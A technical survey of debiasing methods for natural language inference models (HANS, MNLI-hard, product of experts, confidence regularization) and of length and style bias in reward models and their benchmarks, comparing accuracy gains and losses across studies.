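# Accuracy costs and narrow gains of debiasing in natural language inference and in reward models

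## Natural language inference, reward models and the tests used on both

A shortcut, or bias, is a surface feature that predicts the correct label in a model's training data but does not determine it. Debiasing is any change to the data, the training loss or the finished model that aims to reduce reliance on a shortcut. Much debiasing work concerns natural language inference (NLI), the task of judging how the meanings of two sentences relate. Newer work concerns reward models, which score a chatbot's answers during its training and often give long answers high scores regardless of quality. A method can reduce reliance on the shortcut it targets and still reduce accuracy on ordinary data, or leave reliance on every other shortcut unchanged. Detecting either problem requires suitable tests, and the two fields use rather different ones.

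### The NLI task and its shortcuts

An NLI example has a premise, a hypothesis and one of three labels. The label is *entailment* if the hypothesis must be true given the premise, *contradiction* if it must be false, and *neutral* if it could be either. *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data* (Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2018) gives this premise from the Stanford corpus SNLI: "A woman selling bamboo sticks talking to two men on a loading dock." The premise entails "There are at least three people on a loading dock." It contradicts "A woman is not taking money for any of her sticks." It is neutral towards "A woman is selling bamboo sticks to help provide for her family", which may well be true but does not follow from the premise.

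Debiasing experiments usually train on the Multi-Genre NLI corpus (MNLI), which draws on more varied text than SNLI's image captions. *A Broad-Coverage Challenge Corpus for Sentence Understanding through Inference* (Williams, Nangia and Bowman, 2017) describes how 387 crowd workers read lines of existing text and wrote three sentences about each: one definitely correct, one possibly correct and one definitely incorrect. The three labels are therefore nearly equal in number, and a classifier that always gives the most common label scores about 36%. The training set has 392,702 pairs from five genres, including fiction, travel guides and telephone calls. The development and test sets each have a "matched" half from those five genres and a "mismatched" half from five others, such as letters and the 9/11 Commission's report. Four more workers labelled each pair in these two sets, and the majority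 of the five votes became the official label.

Collecting data this way leaves cues to the label in the hypotheses. A worker who has to write a definitely incorrect sentence often negates something, and one who needs a neutral sentence adds a motive or an adjective. Gururangan and colleagues trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses without the premises. It labeled 53.9% of the matched test set correctly, against 35.4% for always guessing the most common label. In MNLI, "nothing" is a sign of contradiction, "because" of a neutral pair and "some" of entailment. Even the most predictive words are infrequent, so this hypothesis-only shortcut consists of many small cues. *Hypothesis-only Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Natural Language Inference* (2024) reports such cues in data written by language models too. Classifiers trained on one such dataset did much better on the other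 model-written datasets than on human-written SNLI.

The other well-known shortcut is word overlap between the two sentences. McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, counted the MNLI training pairs whose hypothesis uses only words from the premise. The label was entailment in 2,158 of them and something else in 261, so a model that always answers "entailment" to such a pair is right 89% of the time. Of the 261 exceptions, 133 have a negation in the premise that the hypothesis lacks (premise "I don't care", hypothesis "I care"), and a model can handle those with a separate rule about negation.

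Pairs with complete overlap are also rare, making up about 0.6% of the training set. At that rate, the matched development set of 9,815 pairs would include about 60 of them, and the overlap rule would fail on only six or seven. Whether a model follows the rule therefore has almost no effect on its ordinary test accuracy.

### HANS and MNLI-hard

A challenge set is a test set designed so that a given shortcut produces wrong answers. McCoy and colleagues built one called HANS (Heuristic Analysis for NLI Systems) around word overlap and two narrower versions of it. In the table, each row's counts include those of the rows below it.

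| Heuristic | What a model would take to be entailed | A pair on which it fails | MNLI training pairs for / against |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical overlap | Any hypothesis made of words from the premise | "The doctor was paid by the actor" / "The doctor paid the actor" | 2,158 / 261 |
| Subsequence | Any unbroken run of words in the premise | "The doctor near the actor danced" / "The actor danced" | 1,274 / 72 |
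| Constituent | Any complete phrase in the premise's parse tree | "If the artist slept, the actor ran" / "The artist slept" | 1,004 / 58 |

For each heuristic, they wrote five sentence templates on which it gives the right answer and five on which it gives the wrong one, then generated 1,000 pairs from every template, for a total of 30,000 pairs, half of them entailed. They left out pairs that a model could solve by plausibility alone, such as pairs in which a book would have to read a student. They used only verbs that occur in the relevant constructions at least 50 times in the MNLI training set, so that unfamiliar grammar would not explain a failure.

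HANS uses two labels instead of MNLI's three because the line between neutral and contradiction was often unclear for its sentences. For example, if the judge helped the actor, the actor may or may not have helped the judge. To score an MNLI model on HANS, researchers take its most probable label and count both neutral and contradiction as "non-entailment". Adding the probabilities of those two labels instead makes little difference.

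A model that always follows the heuristics scores 100% on the entailed half, 0% on the other half and 50% overall. Random guessing would also score about 50% overall, so results for the two halves need to be reported separately. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MNLI. The strongest was BERT, a pretrained language model that Google released in 2018. All four were almost always right on the entailed half, but their accuracy on the other half was below 10% in most cases.

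HANS scores also vary widely between training runs. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) trained BERT on MNLI 100 times, changing only the order of the examples and the starting weights of the final classifier. Accuracy on the matched development set stayed between 83.6% and 84.8%. On HANS pairs that swap only the subject and object ("The doctor visited the lawyer", "The lawyer visited the doctor"), it ranged from 0% to 66%, so a gain on HANS from a single training run is weak evidence for any method.

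Gururangan and colleagues made MNLI-hard by keeping only the examples in the existing MNLI test sets that their hypothesis-only classifier got wrong. The examples it got right form the "easy" subset. The strongest of the three models they tested scored 77.0% on the full matched set, 87.6% on the easy subset and 64.1% on the hard subset. The hard examples are ordinary MNLI examples, so their genre and authorship are not new to the model. HANS, by contrast, consists of template sentences that look little like MNLI, and a model may get them wrong for reasons other than overlap.

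Gururangan and colleagues point out a side effect of this selection when they discuss whether to filter training data the same way. Removing the contradictions that contain "no" leaves the word mostly in neutral and entailed pairs, so it becomes a cue for those labels instead. A model could in principle do better on such a subset by treating "no" as evidence against contradiction, without making any more use of the premise.

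### Reward models

Developers commonly tune a chatbot by reinforcement learning from human feedback. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt and mark one as better, a reward model learns to predict those choices, and an optimization algorithm adjusts the chatbot so that the reward model scores its answers higher. The reward model is usually a copy of a language model with its last layer replaced, so that it outputs a single number $r(x, y)$ for a prompt $x$ and an answer $y$. Developers also use reward models to pick the best of several answers, without training the chatbot further.

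The standard link between scores and choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons. It gives the probability that answer $y_1$ beats answer $y_2$ as

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function. Training minimizes $-\log \sigma(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r))$ averaged over the data, with $y_c$ the chosen answer and $y_r$ the rejected one. Only the difference between the two scores enters the loss. Whatever tends to separate chosen from rejected answers will reduce it, and if annotators picked the longer answer more often than not, then length will do.

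*RM-Bench* (Liu, Yao and colleagues, 2024) includes an example in which an openly available reward model scores a longer wrong answer above a short correct one. The correct answer, to a question about Schrödinger's cat, says that the thought experiment illustrates quantum superposition, and it scores 4.48. Changing "superposition" to "entanglement" makes the answer wrong but lowers the score by 0.01, to 4.47. Adding a clause about the paradoxical nature of quantum mechanics to the wrong answer raises its score by 0.19, to 4.66. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, these scores give the longer wrong answer about a 54% chance of being preferred to the short correct one.

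Length is the most studied shortcut in reward models. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) measures it along with four others: the number of paragraph breaks, exclamation marks, bold text, and the share of the answer's words that also occur in the prompt. The last is a form of word overlap, a shortcut carried over from NLI.

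### RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench

A preference benchmark is a set of answers to shared prompts, where the better answer to each prompt is known. A reward model passes an item if it scores that answer higher.

Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues (2024), in *RewardBench*, assembled the first widely used one. Its core has 2,985 pairs in four sections, and guessing scores 50%:

- Chat (358 pairs) mostly sets an answer from a strong model against one from a much weaker model.
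- Chat Hard (456) consists largely of trick items, in which the rejected answer reads well but responds to a slightly different instruction.
- Safety (740) tests whether the model prefers refusals to harmful requests and real answers to requests that only sound harmful.
- Reasoning (1,431) sets working code against code with a bug, and reference solutions to mathematics problems against wrong solutions from a language model.

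A fifth section, Prior Sets, collects test data from older preference datasets and counts at half weight.

Lambert and colleagues knew of length bias and aimed for chosen answers that are about as long as the rejected ones or shorter. One Chat subset pairs two models of very different quality whose answers average 1,790 and 1,774 characters. Other differences in style remain. Lambert and colleagues warn that the answer formats in the Reasoning section may carry spurious cues, and one of their results is consistent with this. An older reward model from the OpenAssistant project scored 4.3% on the mathematics pairs, where random scoring would give 50%. A model that is wrong this consistently must be responding to something that separates the two kinds of solution and preferring the wrong kind, much as BERT errs consistently on the non-entailed half of HANS.

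*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder successor to RewardBench, with 1,865 prompts, about 70% of them previously unreleased questions from real users. Models score roughly 20 points lower on it than on the original. Its six domains are factuality, mathematics, safety, staying on topic ("Focus"), obeying an exact instruction such as avoiding the letter u, and Ties. In the first five, the model must pick the one right answer out of four, which lowers the score from guessing to 25%. A Ties prompt has many equally good answers ("Name a color of the rainbow"). The Ties score depends partly on whether every correct answer outranks every incorrect one, and partly on whether the gap between correct and incorrect answers is wider than the spread among the correct ones. The overall score is the plain average of the six domain scores, so the 102 Ties prompts count as much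 as the 495 Focus prompts.

Both benchmarks sort their items by skill, and RM-Bench also sorts them by style. Liu and colleagues objected to pairing a strong model's answer with a weak model's, because a reward model can then choose correctly just by recognizing the strong model's style. In most of RM-Bench, GPT-4o wrote both answers, and the rejected one contains an error. For chat prompts, they used a jailbreak to insert a false statement into the correct answer, and human annotators checked the result. For code and mathematics, they sampled GPT-4o repeatedly until it produced one correct and one incorrect solution. For the harmful requests among the safety prompts, an uncensored model wrote the rejected answers.

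They then produced each answer in three styles. The original is detailed and uses Markdown formatting such as headings and bold type. For the second version GPT-4o removed the Markdown, and for the third it summarized the content into a short answer. Three versions of the correct answer against three of the wrong one make nine comparisons per prompt, which fall into three groups:

| Correct answer | Wrong answer: concise | Wrong answer: detailed | Wrong answer: detailed, with Markdown |
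|---|---|---|---|
| Concise | Normal | Hard | Hard |
| Detailed | Easy | Normal | Hard |
| Detailed, with Markdown | Easy | Easy | Normal |

Normal accuracy is the average of the diagonal cells, where the two answers have the same style. Easy accuracy averages the three cells in which the correct answer has the richer style, and Hard accuracy averages the three in which the wrong answer does. Skywork-Reward, a leading reward model of 2024, scored 46.6% on Hard, worse than random guessing.

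The difference in style between the two answers varies a good deal by domain. In chat, the correct answer in the most lopsided Hard comparison averages 40 tokens (word pieces) and the wrong one 489. In code, the gap is smaller, 503 against 658, because a program can be shortened only so much. A Hard score averaged over the domains therefore mixes severe tests of length bias with mild ones.

### Bias-aligned and bias-conflicting examples

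An example is bias-aligned if the shortcut points to the right answer and bias-conflicting if it points to the wrong one. For the word-overlap shortcut, the entailed half of HANS is bias-aligned and the non-entailed half is bias-conflicting. *HypoNLI* (2020) makes the same split for hypothesis cues, with "easy" subsets whose labels agree with the cue in the hypothesis and "hard" subsets whose labels oppose it. This criterion for "hard" is stricter than that of MNLI-hard, which also includes examples with no clear cue if the hypothesis-only classifier got them wrong.

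In reward modelling, the shortcut is a difference between the two answers being compared. Shinoda and colleagues split RewardBench into aligned and conflicting pairs, once for each of their five features. For length, a pair is aligned if the preferred answer is longer and conflicting if it is shorter. The same pair can be aligned for length and conflicting for exclamation marks. RM-Bench combines length and Markdown, with aligned pairs in its Easy comparisons and conflicting pairs in its Hard ones.

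These labels describe the data and assume that the model is biased in the usual direction, which is no longer a safe assumption for length. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested how often five reward models ranked a correct solution to a school mathematics problem above an incorrect one, first with a concise correct solution (171 words on average) and then with a padded one (477 words). The older OpenAssistant model did better when the correct solution was padded, but several newer and stronger models did worse. If a model favours shorter answers, its bias misleads it on the pairs labelled "aligned", so a low score on those pairs can also be a sign of length bias.

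### Which test counts as matched

Debiasing losses aim to make a model learn less from the training examples that a shortcut alone can solve. One natural way to check how much accuracy they lose is a matched test, which uses held-out examples collected in the same way as the training data. For an MNLI model this is the matched development set, used in place of the test set because the test labels are not public. The mismatched development set covers different genres, but its workers were given the same instructions. The hypothesis-only classifier of Gururangan and colleagues did almost as well on it (52.3%) as on the matched set, so the same shortcuts work there. *Mind the Trade-off* (Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych, 2020) accordingly treats both sets as in-distribution, and HANS and MNLI-hard as out-of-distribution.

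For a reward model, the counterpart of the NLI matched set is a held-out split of the preference data on which the model was trained, with prompts, answers and judgements from the same sources. If the longer answer won 60% of the training pairs, it will win about 60% of the held-out pairs. RewardBench, RewardBench 2 and RM-Bench are not matched to a model's training data in this way. Their compilers chose the prompts, produced or selected the answers and checked correctness by their own procedures, and each benchmark has its own mix of aligned and conflicting pairs. RM-Bench, for example, has exactly as many Hard comparisons as Easy ones, whatever the proportion in the training data. The mix matters because overall accuracy is an average over aligned and conflicting pairs, weighted by their numbers. A reward model that stops favouring length could therefore gain accuracy on RewardBench and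 lose it on its own held-out data. A steady or rising benchmark score does not establish that debiasing preserved accuracy on data like the training data, which is what NLI researchers use the matched set to test.

Matched figures are harder to find for reward models. Lambert and colleagues note that popular preference datasets such as UltraFeedback and Nectar have no public validation sets, so developers commonly use test sets from earlier work. The Prior Sets section of RewardBench collects several of these. It is close to a matched test for UltraRM-13b and PairRM, which trained on the training splits of the same datasets, but an outside benchmark for the Starling reward models, which did not. Annotators also disagree so often in the older datasets that accuracy tops out somewhere between 60% and 70%, which makes a loss of a point or two hard to distinguish from noise.

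Held-out accuracy would be harder to interpret for reward models than for NLI even if the split were clean. Whether a premise entails a hypothesis depends on what they mean, regardless of how many words they share. A preference label records which answer an annotator picked, perhaps partly for its length. When a debiased reward model loses accuracy on held-out preferences, it may have become worse at judging quality, or it may have stopped reproducing a preference for long answers that its developers wanted to remove. The benchmarks mostly avoid this ambiguity because many of their rejected answers are wrong for a reason that anyone can check, such as a bug or a false statement.

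## Debiasing losses and their scores on MNLI and HANS

Between 2019 and 2023, several research groups tried to stop NLI models from relying on word overlap or hypothesis cues. They did this without collecting new data, mostly by changing the training loss. Their experiments are now dated, since nearly all fine-tuned BERT-base, which at 110 million parameters is tiny by present standards. They remain useful because they usually report MNLI and HANS accuracy for the same models, so readers can compare the gain on HANS with any drop on MNLI.

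### The bias-only model

Each of these losses needs an estimate of how well the shortcut alone predicts a training example's label. This estimate comes from a bias-only model, a weak classifier that receives only the shortcut features. For hypothesis cues, the model reads the hypothesis without the premise. For word overlap, Clark, Yatskar and Zettlemoyer (2019), in *Don't Take the Easy Way Out*, used a linear classifier with five features: whether the hypothesis is a subsequence of the premise, whether all of its words appear in the premise, the share that do, and the average and maximum distance between the words of the two sentences, measured with word vectors. Overlap separates entailment from the other two labels but does not separate neutral from contradiction, so they made the classifier give those two labels equal probability.

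On a given example, the bias-only model assigns probabilities $b = (b_1, b_2, b_3)$ to the three labels, the main model assigns $p = (p_1, p_2, p_3)$, and $c$ is the true label. Ordinary training minimizes $-\log p_c$. In the methods below, the bias-only model influences training, but the main model makes test predictions alone.

One example illustrates all of the losses. Its premise contains every word of its hypothesis, and its label is entailment. The main model currently assigns probabilities of $(0.5, 0.3, 0.2)$ to entailment, neutral and contradiction, and the bias-only model assigns $(0.9, 0.05, 0.05)$. The main model's ordinary loss is $-\log 0.5 = 0.69$.

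### Example reweighting

The simplest method multiplies the loss on each example by one minus the probability that the bias-only model gives to the true label:

$$L = -(1 - b_c)\log p_c.$$

In the example, the weight is 0.1, so the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.07. If the same pair were labelled neutral, the weight would be 0.95, and almost all of the loss would remain.

In *End-to-End Bias Mitigation by Modelling Biases in Corpora*, Karimi Mahabadi, Belinkov and Henderson (2020) raised this weight to a power $\gamma$ and called the result debiased focal loss. Setting $\gamma = 1$ gives plain reweighting. Their default of $\gamma = 2$ reduces the weight in the example to 0.01.

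Deleting examples is the extreme form of reweighting. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (He, Zha and Wang, 2019) removed every MNLI training example that a classifier with hand-made overlap features labelled correctly, then trained BERT on the rest. Accuracy on the matched development set fell from 84.5% to 51.7%. On HANS, the model labelled nearly every pair as non-entailment, including the entailed pairs. The model overcorrected because training only on exceptions to a shortcut teaches the opposite shortcut.

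### Product of experts

A product of experts multiplies the two models' probabilities label by label and rescales the results to sum to one. The usual notation does this with logarithms and the softmax function, which exponentiates a list of scores and divides by their sum:

$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}(\log p + \log b), \qquad L = -\log \hat p_c.$$

In the example, the products are 0.45, 0.015 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.475, gives entailment a probability of about 0.947. The loss falls from 0.69 to 0.05, which leaves little for the main model to reduce. The gradient also shrinks, to about a tenth of its size. The derivative of the loss with respect to the main model's entailment score is $p_c - 1 = -0.5$ under ordinary training and $\hat p_c - 1 = -0.053$ under the product.

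So far the product acts much like reweighting, but the two losses differ on bias-conflicting examples. Suppose both models give the same outputs as before, but the true label is neutral. The loss on this pair is 1.20 in ordinary training and slightly lower, 1.14, with reweighting. The product assigns neutral a probability of only 0.032, so the loss rises to 3.46, and the downward push on the entailment score nearly doubles, from 0.5 to 0.947. When the bias-only model is confidently wrong, the main model has to favor the true label strongly enough to outweigh that error.

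Clark and colleagues justify the product with Bayes' rule. Divide an example $x$ into its shortcut features $x^b$ and everything else, $x^{-b}$, and assume that the two are independent once the label $c$ is known. Then

$$p(c \mid x) \;\propto\; p(c \mid x^{-b})\,\frac{p(c \mid x^b)}{p(c)}.$$

MNLI's three labels are about equally common, so $p(c)$ makes no difference. The bias-only model supplies $p(c \mid x^b)$, so for the product to match the true probabilities, the main model must supply $p(c \mid x^{-b})$, the label probabilities given everything except the shortcut. If an example held no information beyond its overlap, the best main model would give each label a probability of one third.

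Three groups arrived at this loss at about the same time. He and colleagues described the loss as fitting the residual of a biased classifier and named their version DRiFt. Like Clark and colleagues, they trained the bias-only model first and then froze it. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues trained both models together but kept the bias-only model's own loss from updating any parameters the two shared.

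### Learned-mixin

The independence assumption often fails. The rest of a sentence pair may reveal that the shortcut is unreliable there, and the main model can then learn to cancel the bias-only model's mistake in advance. This helps during training, but the correction remains when the bias-only model is gone. Clark and colleagues therefore let the main model decide, for each example, how far to trust its partner:

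$$\hat p = \mathrm{softmax}\big(\log p + g(x)\log b\big), \qquad g(x) = \log\!\big(1 + e^{\,w \cdot h(x)}\big).$$

Here $h(x)$ is the main model's last hidden layer, $w$ is a learned vector, and the outer function keeps $g$ positive so that training cannot reverse the bias. At $g = 1$ this is the plain product. At $g = 0.2$ the worked example has a combined entailment probability of 0.64 and a loss of 0.45, which is much closer to ordinary training.

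That flexibility lets training drive $g$ to zero everywhere, in which case the main model learns the shortcut as usual. A second version discourages this by penalizing the entropy of $\mathrm{softmax}(g(x)\log b)$, which favours a bias component that is far from uniform. HANS has no development set, so Clark and colleagues chose the strength of the penalty on the test data, which they noted as a caveat. The penalized version's scores are therefore somewhat inflated.

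### Confidence regularization

Utama and colleagues wanted biased examples to keep teaching the task. Their method, confidence regularization, leaves the weight of each example alone and changes the answer the model has to reproduce:

1. Train a "teacher", an ordinary BERT, on MNLI and record its probabilities $t$ for every training example.
2. Let $\beta = b_c$, the bias-only model's probability for the true label.
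3. Soften the teacher's probabilities by raising each to the power $1-\beta$ and rescaling: $s_j = t_j^{\,1-\beta} / \sum_k t_k^{\,1-\beta}$.
4. Train a new BERT to match $s$, with the loss $-\sum_j s_j \log p_j$.

If the teacher gives $(0.9, 0.07, 0.03)$ for the worked example and $\beta = 0.9$, the exponent is 0.1 and the target becomes about $(0.40, 0.31, 0.29)$. Entailment is still the top answer, but only by 0.09. With $\beta = 0.05$, its probability would fall only from 0.9 to 0.89.

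The main model's probability of 0.5 for entailment is now slightly too high, so the loss pushes it down towards 0.40. A product of experts would still push it up weakly. The method has no strength setting to tune, which is useful when there is no development set.

### MNLI and HANS in *Mind the Trade-off*

Utama and colleagues compared the last three losses using the same bias-only models and five training runs per method. Undebiased BERT averaged 61.1% on HANS. The product of experts raised this to 69.2%, confidence regularization to 69.1%, and learned-mixin (at the penalty strength Clark and colleagues used) to 64.9%. The standard deviations between runs were 2.6, 1.2 and 2.4 points, respectively, so the first two methods performed about equally, though confidence regularization varied less between runs. Nearly all of confidence regularization's gain came from the subsequence pairs (52.7%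 to 66.5%) and the constituent pairs (57.9% to 67.2%). On the lexical-overlap pairs, its accuracy rose only from 72.4% to 73.3%.

The methods differed more on MNLI. The product of experts lost 1.6 points on the matched test set. Confidence regularization lost nothing, scoring 84.7% against BERT's 84.6%, and learned-mixin lost little. Because the test server limits submissions, each method's score comes from a single model, the one with the median challenge-set result. On the matched development set, the five-run average was 84.3% both with confidence regularization and without debiasing.

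Some of the HANS gain comes simply from learning from a teacher, a known way to regularize a network. When Utama and colleagues trained a new BERT on the teacher's unsoftened probabilities, without a bias-only model, HANS accuracy still rose from 61.1% to 64.4%, roughly 40% of the total improvement, and MNLI accuracy rose by 0.3 points.

Two of the three debiasing methods also improved calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches its accuracy. On matched MNLI, product of experts lowered the expected calibration error from 9.0 to 7.7 and confidence regularization lowered it to 5.4, but learned-mixin raised it to 9.9.

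### Hypothesis cues, fact checking and paraphrases

The ranking changes when the methods target the hypothesis-only shortcut and are tested on MNLI-hard. On the matched half of MNLI-hard, the product of experts gained 3.0 points (76.8% to 79.8%), learned-mixin 2.4 and confidence regularization 1.5. The first two lost accuracy on MNLI's matched development set. Learned-mixin, which had kept its MNLI accuracy when trained against overlap, fell from 84.3% to 80.5%, and the product of experts fell to 83.5%. Confidence regularization rose slightly, to 84.6%, though its single test submission scored half a point below BERT's.

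MNLI-hard is a subset of the MNLI test set, so comparing a model's scores on the two shows how it did on the remaining, easier examples. The learned-mixin model scored 79.2% on the hard matched examples and 79.5% on the whole matched test set, so it must have been about equally accurate on easy and hard examples. The gap between them narrowed mostly because debiasing made the model worse at the easy ones.

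Utama and colleagues repeated the comparison on FEVER, a fact-checking dataset in which a model decides whether evidence supports a claim, refutes it or does neither. A model can often guess the label from the claim's wording alone, and a challenge set called FEVER-Symmetric removes that advantage. The product of experts gained 3.8 points on the first version of the challenge set and lost 2.5 on ordinary FEVER data. Learned-mixin gained 2.5 points on the first version but only 0.5 on the second, and lost 2.7 on ordinary data. Confidence regularization gained 2.6 points and also improved on ordinary data, from 85.8% to 86.4%. An older reweighting scheme, based on how strongly word pairs in the claim are associated with each label, did as well as the product of experts on the first version and better on the second, and lost only 0.3 points on ordinary data.

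The results on paraphrases were much worse. Quora Question Pairs (QQP) asks whether two questions are duplicates. Its challenge set, PAWS, consists of question pairs with nearly the same words, most of which are not duplicates. Accuracy by class was as follows:

| Loss | QQP duplicates | QQP non-duplicates | PAWS duplicates | PAWS non-duplicates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 88.4 | 92.5 | 96.9 | 9.8 |
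| Learned-mixin | 77.5 | 91.9 | 69.7 | 51.7 |
| Product of experts | 80.8 | 93.5 | 71.0 | 49.9 |
| Confidence regularization | 85.0 | 91.5 | 91.0 | 19.8 |

The product of experts gained 40 points on PAWS non-duplicates and lost 26 on PAWS duplicates. With the two classes weighted equally, its PAWS accuracy rose only from about 53% to 60%. Much of the apparent progress is a change in the model's default answer for similar-looking question pairs, from "duplicate" towards "not a duplicate". The same change lowered its accuracy on duplicates in ordinary QQP data by nearly eight points.

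Confidence regularization also lost accuracy on QQP, dropping 3.4 points on ordinary duplicates while gaining only 10 points on PAWS non-duplicates. Utama and colleagues attribute this to the training data. The overlap classifier gives the right label a probability above 0.8 for 53% of QQP examples, compared with 12% in MNLI. Most of the softened targets in QQP are therefore close to uniform and carry little information. The method's ability to keep its accuracy on MNLI thus depends on having many examples that the shortcut does not solve. When the researchers added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training data, confidence regularization reached 77.1% on the remaining PAWS pairs, compared with 71.6% for ordinary BERT trained on the same mixture.

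Utama and colleagues also took a product-of-experts model trained against overlap bias and, at test time, multiplied its probabilities by those of the bias-only model. MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, and HANS accuracy fell back to its original low level. The main model had thus lost accuracy largely on examples that the bias-only model can solve, probably because the training loss had provided little signal on them.

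### Debiasing without naming the shortcut

The methods above all require someone to know the shortcut and write features for it. *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, a second paper by Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), replaces the hand-made bias-only model with a BERT trained for three passes over just 2,000 MNLI examples. Large pretrained models tend to learn simple surface patterns first, so this briefly trained copy should rely mostly on shortcuts. Its probabilities on the rest of the training set are then used as $b$ in any of the losses above.

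The substitute, a shallow model, seems to learn the known shortcuts. Ten shallow models scored between 79% and 85% on the development examples that an overlap classifier solves and between 56% and 59% on the others. When the examples were split by hypothesis cues instead, the ranges were 72–77% and 48–50%. One shallow model failed to train and guessed at random, but this kind of failure is easy to notice.

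A half-trained BERT also gets many examples right without relying on shortcuts, and the loss then discounts these too. Without further changes, the product of experts scored 80.7% on MNLI, 2.2 points below the version with hand-made overlap features. To recover some of this accuracy, Utama and colleagues gradually weakened the bias-only model's influence during training. They raised its probabilities to a power that falls steadily from 1 to 0.8 and rescaled them. By the end of training, the 0.9 in the worked example counts as about 0.83. This annealing raised MNLI accuracy by 1.2 points and lowered HANS accuracy by 1.7 points. On QQP and PAWS, they also let the power fall to zero, which turns the loss back into the ordinary one by the end of training. The challenge-set gains disappeared, so a model can still learn a shortcut from examples that regain their weight late in training.

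Jeon, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Bias Mitigation through Bias Experts in Natural Language Understanding*, changed how the bias-only model is trained. A three-way classifier must share its probability among the labels, and they found that this makes it learn shortcuts more slowly and the real task more quickly, although a bias-only model is meant to learn the shortcuts. They therefore trained three small yes-or-no classifiers, one per label (for example, "entailment or not"). Each classifier's training gives extra weight to easy examples of its own label and difficult examples of the other labels, with difficulty measured by a preliminary model's confidence. A softmax over the three outputs gives $b$ in a product of experts.

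Their model scored 72.6% on HANS, up from 62.4%, and 82.7% on MNLI, down from 84.5%. Within HANS, accuracy rose from about 27% to 52% on the non-entailed half and fell from about 99% to 94% on the entailed half.

Jeon and colleagues also report that the gap between MNLI and HANS accuracy shrank from 22.1 to 10.1 points, which they take as a sign of a better balance between the two. A smaller gap is a poor measure of balance because a model can narrow it by getting worse on MNLI, and a drop in MNLI accuracy accounts for 1.8 of the 12 points. Elsewhere in the paper, they acknowledge this drop and warn that in an application such as medical imaging, a similar drop would mean more errors on the majority of cases.

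### Changing the data instead of the loss

Wu, Gardner and colleagues (2022), in *Generating Data to Mitigate Spurious Correlations in Natural Language Inference Datasets*, left the loss alone and changed the training set. They fine-tuned GPT-2, a text generator, to write new premises, labels and hypotheses in the manner of MNLI. A stronger NLI model, RoBERTa-large, then discarded the examples whose labels it doubted. Finally they filtered out examples whose surface features went too closely with the label. For a feature $x$ found in $n$ examples, a fraction $\hat p(l \mid x)$ of which have the label $l$, they computed

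$$z = \frac{\hat p(l \mid x) - 1/3}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{3}\cdot\tfrac{2}{3}\,/\,n}},$$

the number of standard errors by which that fraction departs from an even split among the three labels. In the original MNLI training set, 2,158 of the 2,419 pairs with complete word overlap are entailed, which gives a $z$ of about 58. The features they tracked included single words, word pairs, sentence length, overlap and the predictions of a hypothesis-only BERT.

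Two of their datasets differ in whether they keep all of MNLI. Z-Aug keeps all of it and adds only generated examples that lack MNLI's most biased features. Seq-Z filters MNLI before adding generated examples, so it also discards real training data. Both contain about 744,000 examples, nearly twice as many as MNLI.

### The paired changes

The table gives the change from ordinary BERT training in the same study, in percentage points. MNLI figures are for the matched development set unless marked otherwise.

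| Study | Method | Ordinary BERT (MNLI / HANS) | Change on MNLI | Change on HANS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 / about 52 | −2.8 | about +17 |
| Clark and colleagues | Reweighting | 84.2 / 62.4 | −0.7 | +6.8 |
| | Product of experts | | −1.3 | +5.5 |
| | Learned-mixin | | +0.1 | +1.6 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | | −0.3 | +3.8 |
| Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues | Product of experts | 84.5 / 61.9 | −0.3 | +4.4 |
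| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 2 | | −0.6 | +7.4 |
| | Debiased focal loss, γ = 3 | | −1.8 | +10.1 |
| Utama and colleagues, known shortcut | Product of experts | 84.3 / 61.1 | −1.6 (test set) | +8.1 |
| | Learned-mixin with entropy penalty | | slight loss | +3.8 |
| | Confidence regularization | | 0.0 | +8.0 |
| Utama and colleagues, unknown shortcut, annealed | Reweighting | 84.5 / 61.5 | −2.2 | +8.2 |
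| | Product of experts | | −2.6 | +5.3 |
| | Confidence regularization | | −0.2 | +5.6 |
| Wu and colleagues | Z-Aug data | 83.9 / 54.4 | +0.9 | +8.2 |
| | Seq-Z data | | −1.3 | +13.3 |
| Jeon and colleagues | Bias experts, full training | 84.5 / 62.4 | −1.8 | +10.2 |
| | Bias experts, 10,000 steps | | −1.2 | +8.6 |
| | Bias experts, 2,000 steps | | −0.7 | +5.6 |

He and colleagues report HANS results as F1 scores, which combine precision and recall, for each of the two labels. HANS has the same number of examples for each label, so the two F1 scores together determine the accuracy. The figures in their row are accuracies calculated from those scores.

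Changes in HANS scores are easier to compare within a study than between studies because the baselines differ. Ordinary BERT scored 54.4% in the experiments of Wu and colleagues and over 61% in most of the others. Seq-Z started from the lower baseline, so although it had the second-largest gain in the table, it ended at 67.7%, below confidence regularization at 69.1%.

Three methods have no reported loss of accuracy on MNLI: confidence regularization against a known shortcut, learned-mixin without the penalty, and Z-Aug. The learned-mixin result means little, because a method that hardly changes the model will preserve its accuracy, and its gain of 1.6 points on HANS is smaller than the usual spread between runs. Z-Aug improved both scores, but it also doubled the training data and used the judgements of a stronger model, so its MNLI gain may have little to do with debiasing. Confidence regularization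 comes closest to improving HANS without lowering MNLI accuracy through a change to the loss alone. Its annealed version, for unknown shortcuts, lowers MNLI accuracy by 0.2 points, which is within the noise.

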